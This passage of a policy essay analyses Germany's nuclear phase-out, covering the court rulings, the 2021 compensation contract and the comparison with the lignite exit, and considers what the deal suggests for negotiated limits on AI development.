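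The 2011 law, dated 31 July, made these closures permanent. It withdrew all 1,804 TWh of the 2010 extension and, for the first time, set closing dates. Eight reactors lost their right to run on 6 August 2011, and the other nine were to follow in stages by the end of 2022. The 2002 caps still applied, so a reactor had to stop when it reached its closing date or its cap, whichever came first.

Parliament used the 32-year standard lifetime from the 2000 agreement as a benchmark for the shutdown dates. Almost every reactor got roughly 32 years or more, but Krümmel got 27.4. E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the law in the Constitutional Court.

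### What the Constitutional Court protected

The companies challenged the later acceleration of the phase-out, but none had challenged the 2002 phase-out itself. The Federal Constitutional Court therefore had to decide how far the negotiated electricity quantities were protected against changes by a later parliament.

The court first rejected the companies' broadest claim, holding that a nuclear licence is a permit for a dangerous activity and not property. It held that the electricity quantities are not property in their own right either, because their holder can use them only in a German reactor and can transfer them only within limits. But they determine what an owner may do with a power station, which is property, so they share its protection.

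The judges also found no expropriation, which under German law requires the state to acquire property for itself or for someone else. Here the state had only restricted the use of property. Compensation was therefore not automatic and depended on whether the burden was proportionate and fairly distributed. Parliament had wide latitude because nuclear power carries extreme risks. It could respond to Fukushima without new evidence about the safety of German reactors, because how much of such a risk to tolerate is partly a political judgement.

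The judges treated the two sets of quantities differently. The companies had given nothing of their own for the 1,804 TWh added in 2010, which the judges regarded as a politically motivated grant. The grant had also existed for only a few months, too short for the companies to have built their business around it. Parliament could therefore withdraw it without compensation, except for investments the companies had made in reliance on it.

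The 2002 quantities, by contrast, compensated the owners for giving up the right to run their plants without a time limit. They were also the core of a transitional arrangement that the state had told the companies they could rely on. The judges cited the guarantee of undisturbed operation, which the coalition had copied from the Atomkonsens into the reasons for its bill. A parliament may cut such an arrangement short only if it expects serious harm to the public from letting it continue, and a change of political opinion is not enough. The Mülheim-Kärlich allowance deserved at least as much protection, because RWE had dropped a lawsuit in exchange for it.

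The closing dates left Vattenfall with about 46 TWh that it could not use in its own reactors, or 30 per cent of its original allocation. RWE had between 36 and 42 TWh left over, which was only 5 to 6 per cent of its allocation but still about four years of output from one reactor. E.ON could use at least 35 TWh more than it held, and EnBW at least 9 TWh more. RWE and Vattenfall could in theory sell to these two rivals, but as the only buyers, E.ON and EnBW would largely set the price. The judges concluded that the law violated the property rights of RWE and Vattenfall and treated them unequally.

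One objection was that Vattenfall was itself to blame for Krümmel's unused allowance, since the plant had stood idle for years and still had 88 of its 158 TWh left. The court rejected this because the 2002 amendment limited output, not time, so an owner was entitled to take as long as it needed. The lack of a deadline had let the companies wait for a more favourable government, and it now also protected them from a hostile one.

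The court gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to allow more generation, pay compensation or find some other remedy. It pointed out that a different order of closing dates could have avoided the problem without changing the final exit date. The liability resulted largely from how parliament had drafted the law in 2011.

The deal therefore bound later governments only in a limited way, since Parliament could override it but had to compensate the companies for what it took. The bargain itself clearly mattered for Mülheim-Kärlich, but it is harder to say how much of the remaining protection came from the negotiation. The judges relied mainly on the law and its stated reasons, and a coalition that had imposed similar electricity quantities without the companies' consent might have created much the same expectation.

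### The failed repair and the 2021 settlement

Parliament passed a compensation law in July 2018. It was to take effect once the European Commission approved the payments under its state aid rules or stated "in a binding manner" that no approval was necessary. The Commission's competition department sent a letter with an informal assessment, and the environment ministry announced that the law was in force. Vattenfall complained again, and the Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020* (2020) that an informal letter is not binding and that the law had never taken effect.

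They added that it would have been inadequate anyway, because it limited compensation to two thirds of the unused quantity at Brunsbüttel and half of that at Krümmel, matching Vattenfall's shares in the plants. E.ON owned the rest, and depending on how the two companies divided their transfers, Vattenfall could have received less than its full share.

The government now negotiated with the companies, as its predecessor had done in 2000. The *Entwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021) explained that any rule made without the companies' agreement would probably lead to more lawsuits. The two sides signed a contract on 25 March 2021, and the bill set out the payments.

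| Company | For unusable 2002 quantities (€ million) | For investments made in reliance on the 2010 extension (€ million) | Total (€ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vattenfall | 1,425.4 | – | 1,425.4 |
| RWE | 860.4 | 20.0 | 880.4 |
| EnBW | – | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| E.ON | – | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Total | 2,285.8 | 142.5 | 2,428.3 |

The contract, printed in the Bundesregierung's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021), values the electricity at €33.22 per megawatt-hour. At that price, RWE's 25.9 TWh comes to €860.4 million and Vattenfall's 48.4 TWh to €1,606 million. E.ON bought 13 TWh of Vattenfall's share for €181 million, and the state paid the rest of the €1,606 million.

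E.ON's price was only €13.92 per megawatt-hour. According to the contract, E.ON's nuclear subsidiary would not pay more and Vattenfall would not accept that price, so the state paid the difference. The court's worry about a market with two buyers was justified.

In return, the companies ended all their lawsuits over the faster exit, including the international arbitration case Vattenfall had brought against Germany under the Energy Charter Treaty. They also waived future claims, whereas in 2000 the two sides had only assumed there would be none. Unlike the 2000 agreement, the new contract specified what would happen if parliament changed the terms substantially. The parties would renegotiate, and until then the companies would not have to drop their cases.

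Both sides said they were content. According to Clean Energy Wire, environment minister Svenja Schulze said the compensation was well below the companies' original demands. Vattenfall's chief executive, Anna Borg, called it a "conservative implementation" of the rulings but acceptable in the end, according to IndustryEMEA's *Understanding to terminate disputes on German nuclear phase out*.

The record favours the deal's supporters on whether negotiating avoided compensation. The state paid nothing for the 2002 caps themselves, and it paid the €2.4 billion because it later departed from the deal. However, a court might also have upheld caps imposed without the companies' consent.

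### The last shutdowns, and how much the reactors produced

Russia's attack on Ukraine and the resulting energy crisis delayed the phase-out once more. A law of 4 December 2022 moved the closing date of the last three reactors from 31 December 2022 to 15 April 2023. The reactors could use only the fuel already on site.

Parliament also had to excuse the last three reactors from a safety review. Their last one was in 2009, and the next was due ten years later. *Fragen zur Genehmigung von Atomkraftwerken* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2024) explains that they had not needed it because they were to close within three years. That earlier exemption came from the 2000 agreement. Because of it, the reactors closed more than 13 years after their last full review.

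All nine reactors that survived 2011 outlasted the 32 years.

| Reactor | 32 years end | Shutdown | Extra time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grafenrheinfeld | Jun 2014 | Jun 2015 | 1 year |
| Gundremmingen B | Jul 2016 | Dec 2017 | 1 year 5 months |
| Philippsburg 2 | Apr 2017 | Dec 2019 | 2 years 8 months |
| Gundremmingen C | Jan 2017 | Dec 2021 | 4 years 11 months |
| Grohnde | Feb 2017 | Dec 2021 | 4 years 11 months |
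| Brokdorf | Dec 2018 | Dec 2021 | 3 years |
| Isar 2 | Apr 2020 | Apr 2023 | 3 years |
| Emsland | Jun 2020 | Apr 2023 | 2 years 10 months |
| Neckarwestheim 2 | Apr 2021 | Apr 2023 | 2 years |

Stay had predicted in 2000 that the caps would last almost 35 years, and for the youngest reactors he was close.

Total output under the caps also came close to the negotiated 2,623 TWh. The 2021 law barred 59.3 TWh from any further transfer: 25.9 from Mülheim-Kärlich, 26.0 from Krümmel and 7.3 from Brunsbüttel. No reactor could produce this electricity, so output under the caps up to the end of 2022 cannot have exceeded 2,564 TWh. Actual output was probably not far below that. Between July 2019 and January 2021 E.ON's reactors at Grohnde, Brokdorf and Isar took over 39 TWh from Krümmel, and E.ON is unlikely to have paid for more in 2021 without expecting to use it.

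These transfers help separate the effects of the deal from those of Fukushima. The 2002 caps still constrained E.ON near the end, because its last reactors needed Krümmel's allowance to reach their closing dates. In December 2010 more than 900 TWh of the original quantities remained, about seven years of output at that year's rate. The last few reactors would have run longer than that as the others closed. If the caps had stayed unchanged after 2002, the exit would probably still have come in the 2020s.

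Compared with the 2002 amendment, the 2011 law cut the total electricity allowance by only about 2 per cent. It had a larger effect on timing, because it closed eight reactors at once and set a fixed date for the exit. Compared with the law in force at the time of the Fukushima accident, it cut the allowance by 1,804 TWh. The accident thus led Germany to return to roughly the amount of electricity the companies had agreed to in 2000.

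### The debate in 2026

Chancellor Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, called the exit a "serious strategic mistake" in January 2026 and "irreversible" in March.

Some engineers disagree with the second statement. In June, former managers of plants including Emsland, Biblis, Philippsburg and Brokdorf wrote to Merz that restarting reactors was "technically feasible and sensible", according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). They cited a study by the consultancy Radiant Energy Group and the pro-nuclear association Nuklearia, which concluded that up to 14 reactors could return to service. The managers conceded that the present operators have no interest in restarting them, but argued that only nuclear law holds back other investors. In November, the expert council of the think tank R21 also called for a larger role for nuclear power,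 according to Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026).

The 2002 ban on licensing new plants was still in force in September 2024, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. In June 2026 the former managers were still asking for changes to the Act. By the prevailing legal view, the ban does not cover plants that already had a licence. When a reactor reaches its closing date, it loses the right to generate electricity, but the rest of its licence continues. In *Laufzeitverlängerung für Kernkraftwerke*, a legal opinion for the Bavarian government, Raetzke (2022) concluded that parliament could restore this right at Gundremmingen C without a new licence. The reactor had closed three months before the opinion.

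The physical obstacles are now larger than the legal ones. All the reactors are at some stage of decommissioning. The study the managers cited assumes that dismantling stops in January 2027. According to the government's latest report, summarised on 26 November in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bericht zum Rückbau von Atomkraftwerken vorgelegt* (2026), the operators can meet their dismantling obligations for the next three financial years.

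## How far the deal can be copied: the coal phase-out and limits on AI

In 2020 the German government negotiated a second phase-out, this time with the companies that burn lignite, a soft brown coal. The parties included RWE and EnBW, which had both signed the nuclear deal, and LEAG, which runs mines and power stations in Lusatia in eastern Germany. The cabinet approved a draft in June 2020 and a revised text in December, and the parties signed in 2021 after the Bundestag consented.

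### The lignite contract

The table compares the nuclear deal with the June draft of the lignite contract, in *Zustimmung zur Unterzeichnung des öffentlich-rechtlichen Vertrages zur Reduzierung und Beendigung der Braunkohleverstromung* (BMWi, BMF and BMU, 2020). The final text, *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag zur Reduzierung und Beendigung der Braunkohleverstromung in Deutschland* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), has the same main parts.

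| | Nuclear deal, 2000–2002 | Lignite contract, 2020–2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit | A cap on each reactor's output, with no closing dates | A closing date for each plant, the last in 2038 |
| Payment | None for the caps | €2.6 billion to RWE, €1.75 billion to LEAG |
| Legal form | An agreement, then a statute | A statute with the dates and sums, plus a contract |
| Lawsuits | Both sides "assume" there will be no compensation claims | The companies waive lawsuits and international arbitration |

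The nuclear deal influenced the coal exit mainly through an adviser. *Elf Eckpunkte für einen Kohlekonsens* (2016), a plan by the think tank Agora Energiewende for a coal exit by 2040, called for a consensus "analogous" to the nuclear one. Each plant would get a remaining lifetime, and companies could transfer lifetimes between plants in the same lignite region. The government would pay nothing for closures but would promise not to single out coal for further climate rules, much as it had promised in 2000 not to single out nuclear power. Agora's director at the time was Patrick Graichen, who later became a state secretary.

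According to its preamble, the lignite contract carries out the recommendations of a coal commission that reported in January 2019. The preamble does not mention the nuclear deal. In *Stellungnahme im Rahmen der öffentlichen Anhörung des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Energie*, the law professor Kreuter-Kirchhof (2020) also traced the choice of a contract to that commission.

The coal phase-out set fixed closing dates, so a lignite plant cannot stay open longer by standing idle, as the nuclear plants Biblis and Brunsbüttel had done. But the dates do not limit how much coal a plant burns before it closes, whereas the nuclear caps limited total electricity output. A cap on emissions would have been possible, although in *Ein Kohleausstieg nach dem Vorbild des Atomausstiegs?*, a 2017 legal opinion for Agora, Däuper, Michaels and colleagues thought carbon budgets would be harder to reconcile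 with European law than closing dates.

The payments are harder to explain. Däuper and colleagues concluded from the Constitutional Court's 2016 ruling on the nuclear exit that parliament could also end coal power without the companies' consent, and that it could close plants more than 25 years old without compensation, in most cases after a year's notice. They thought lignite might justify longer notice or some payment, because closing a power station can also close the mine that feeds it.

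The government nevertheless agreed to pay €4.35 billion in 15 yearly instalments, which the companies must spend on restoring the mines. If Däuper and colleagues were right, the government paid part of this money to avoid lawsuits. But no court tested their view, and their client wanted a coal exit.

The draft waiver bars the companies from challenging the coal law in the Constitutional Court or supporting anyone else who does. They also give up arbitration under investment treaties, which Vattenfall had used to contest the nuclear exit. A company that breaks this promise loses its compensation. At the signing, Andreas Feicht, a state secretary in the economics ministry, spoke of decisive advantages for the federal government, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German government and coal power companies sign lignite phase-out agreement*.

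The lignite companies also got more legal certainty than the utilities had in 2000. A legal opinion published by the environment ministry, BMU (2007), found that the Atomkonsens was not legally binding. The lignite companies have a binding contract that covers changes of policy. Parliament can still legislate, but if it moves the closing dates forward or introduces a carbon price aimed at lignite, the companies can demand new terms. If talks fail for twelve months, they can go to court. A general rise in carbon prices does not give them the right to new terms, although it affects lignite most.

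One clause of the coal phase-out lets the government bring forward closures planned for after 2030 by up to three years without paying more, if it decides at least five years ahead. The government is to consider this at reviews in 2026, 2029 and 2032. The nuclear deal contained no such clause, so in 2011 parliament had no agreed way to shorten the reactors' lives.

The contract has weaknesses too. The law firm GGSC warned that the constitutional limits of such contracts were unsettled, and advised the Bundestag to make sure that this one did not restrict later parliaments' use of the reviews. Kreuter-Kirchhof pointed out that the federal states, which must approve the changed mining plans, were not parties to the contract. If an approval came late, a mine operator would be in a "legal dead end", obliged to change its mining without permission to do so. The states had not signed the nuclear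 deal either, although they supervised the reactors.

### What writers on AI have taken from Germany

Some researchers who study whether societies could slow or limit AI look for precedents in other technologies. Those who use the German case have focused on Fukushima and said little about the negotiations.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger, examines why some countries give up a technology they could expect to benefit greatly from. It covers the 2000 decision in one sentence, noting that a coalition decided on a slow phase-out and that this was reversed under Merkel. Heninger groups Germany with the countries that chose to leave nuclear power after Fukushima. He compares the accident to a "warning shot", an event that does limited harm but turns opinion against a technology. He concludes that politicians and the public can react decisively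 to such events, though not always wisely.

That is a fair account of 2011, but it leaves out that the 2011 law largely restored the limit the companies had accepted in 2000. Without the earlier deal, Merkel's government would have had no agreed quantities to return to and no 32-year benchmark for setting the dates.

Supporters of protests against AI also cite Germany. One of them, after a few hours' reading, estimated that protest had raised the chance of the 2011–2023 phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points. Even if the figure is right, it leaves out an indirect effect of protest. The anti-nuclear movement helped create the Greens, who entered government in 1998 and negotiated the caps.

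*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, surveys dozens of technologies that states or companies delayed or abandoned, from weather weapons to a Soviet internet. Maas argues that people underestimate how often this happens because unbuilt technologies leave few traces. He also writes that it seems to have been easier for a state to hold back on its own when the path to a working product was long and uncertain with no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution was in control, and when the public was averse to the technology. He finds these conditions absent or weaker for AI.

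Maas does not discuss the German phase-out, which fits his list badly. The reactors were already working and profitable, and several companies owned them. Of the features he lists, only public aversion was clearly present. The limit came about anyway because the government let the owners keep earning money from the reactors for years. So a technology can lack most of these features and still be open to a negotiated limit, at least when its owners mainly want to keep what they already have.

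*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the first atomic bombs, deterrence, arms control, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the safety regulation of power stations. None of the lessons Hatz reports comes from a phase-out. Many of the works stress that private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology in its early years. The German phase-out is a closer match on this point than the Manhattan Project, because the government had to bargain with companies that owned the plants, could sue and had shareholders to satisfy.

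Leaving out the deal therefore loses the evidence on how such bargaining works, including what the companies asked for in return for a limit, how some of them kept old plants running until a friendlier government took office, and what the state had to pay when it broke the terms.

### Where AI companies differ from the utilities

None of these works compares the German utilities with AI companies, so the parallels below are not theirs.

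The largest difference is that a ban on new models would take more from AI companies than the ban on new plants took from the German utilities. According to AI Impacts, Germany began building no new reactors after 1982. The utilities therefore lost little by accepting the ban, and in return they could run their existing reactors undisturbed. Most of an AI company's value lies in its next model, because customers can leave an old one as soon as a rival releases something better. A deal on the German pattern, protecting existing models and banning new ones, would leave the companies with the less valuable part of their business.

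Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) to pause training more capable future models if its safety measures fell behind. But no government negotiated that promise, and the company can rewrite it.

The age of the reactors also made the German deal easier. At the beginning of 2000 they were between 10 and 31 years old, and the coalition could argue that 32 years were enough to recover the investment and earn a profit. AI companies are still building their data centres, so a limit now would affect investments that have earned back little. But AI chips become outdated within years rather than decades, so a transition period long enough to recover their cost could be much shorter than the one the utilities received.

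**Measuring the limit** would be harder for AI. A calibrated meter at each reactor recorded its output, and each terawatt-hour produced roughly the same amount of waste. Software has no such meter. Several works in Hatz's review suggest controlling the specialised chips, since they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. One argues that this could make checking compliance about as manageable as it was in nuclear arms control. Others point out that chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation that inspectors could detect, and that a trained model can spread once somebody releases its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

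A cap on computing power would also limit AI less over time, because better methods get more capability out of the same chips. The transfer rule would need to change too. In Germany, companies could normally move allowances only from older reactors to newer ones, which were generally safer. The newest AI model is usually the most capable and may be the most dangerous, so copying the German rule could move computing power to the riskiest models.

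Four companies initialled the German agreement in 2000, and only a handful now train the most advanced AI models. But the four German companies controlled nearly all of the country's reactors, and a newcomer could not have built one unnoticed. Getting all the important AI developers to sign is harder. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, but Meta refused. The code asks developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks, but largely lets each company define how much risk is acceptable. The German deal specified how much more electricity each reactor could generate.

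The utilities could not move their reactors abroad, so they could only close them or run them on German terms. An AI company cannot move a finished data centre either, but it can build the next one in another country and serve the same customers from there. Imports replaced some of the electricity lost in the German phase-out, as Jarvis and colleagues found, but this gave no other country a lasting advantage over Germany. Governments fear that a pause in AI would give other countries such an advantage. Maas describes the common worry that if careful developers hold back, less careful ones will take the lead. A national deal could not remove this worry, and AI companies could use it in negotiations in a way that the German utilities could not.

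The threat of legislation is the condition governments can do most to create. In 2000 the coalition had a majority and could also put pressure on the reactor operators through transport permits and taxes. The coal commission recommended a similar threat, under which the government would impose the closures by regulation if the companies had not agreed to a contract by 30 June 2020. According to an expert statement published by the Bundestag, an early version of the coal bill contained this option, but it was removed shortly before the bill passed. By then the government and the companies had negotiated a draft contract.

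Governments also have administrative powers over the AI industry. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Officials can tighten these controls without a new law, as German officials could with permits for spent-fuel transports. A company that depends on such decisions has reason to bargain. But the export controls don't limit what models American companies may train.

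If a government did negotiate a limit on training, the lignite contract's clause on early closures might serve it better than the nuclear caps. Nobody knows how dangerous AI models will be in several years, and a fixed allowance would protect the companies even if the risk turned out larger than expected. A clause like the one for lignite would let the state tighten the limit without compensating the companies, within a range and after a notice period that both sides had accepted in advance. Five years' notice, however, would be far too long for models that companies replace within months.
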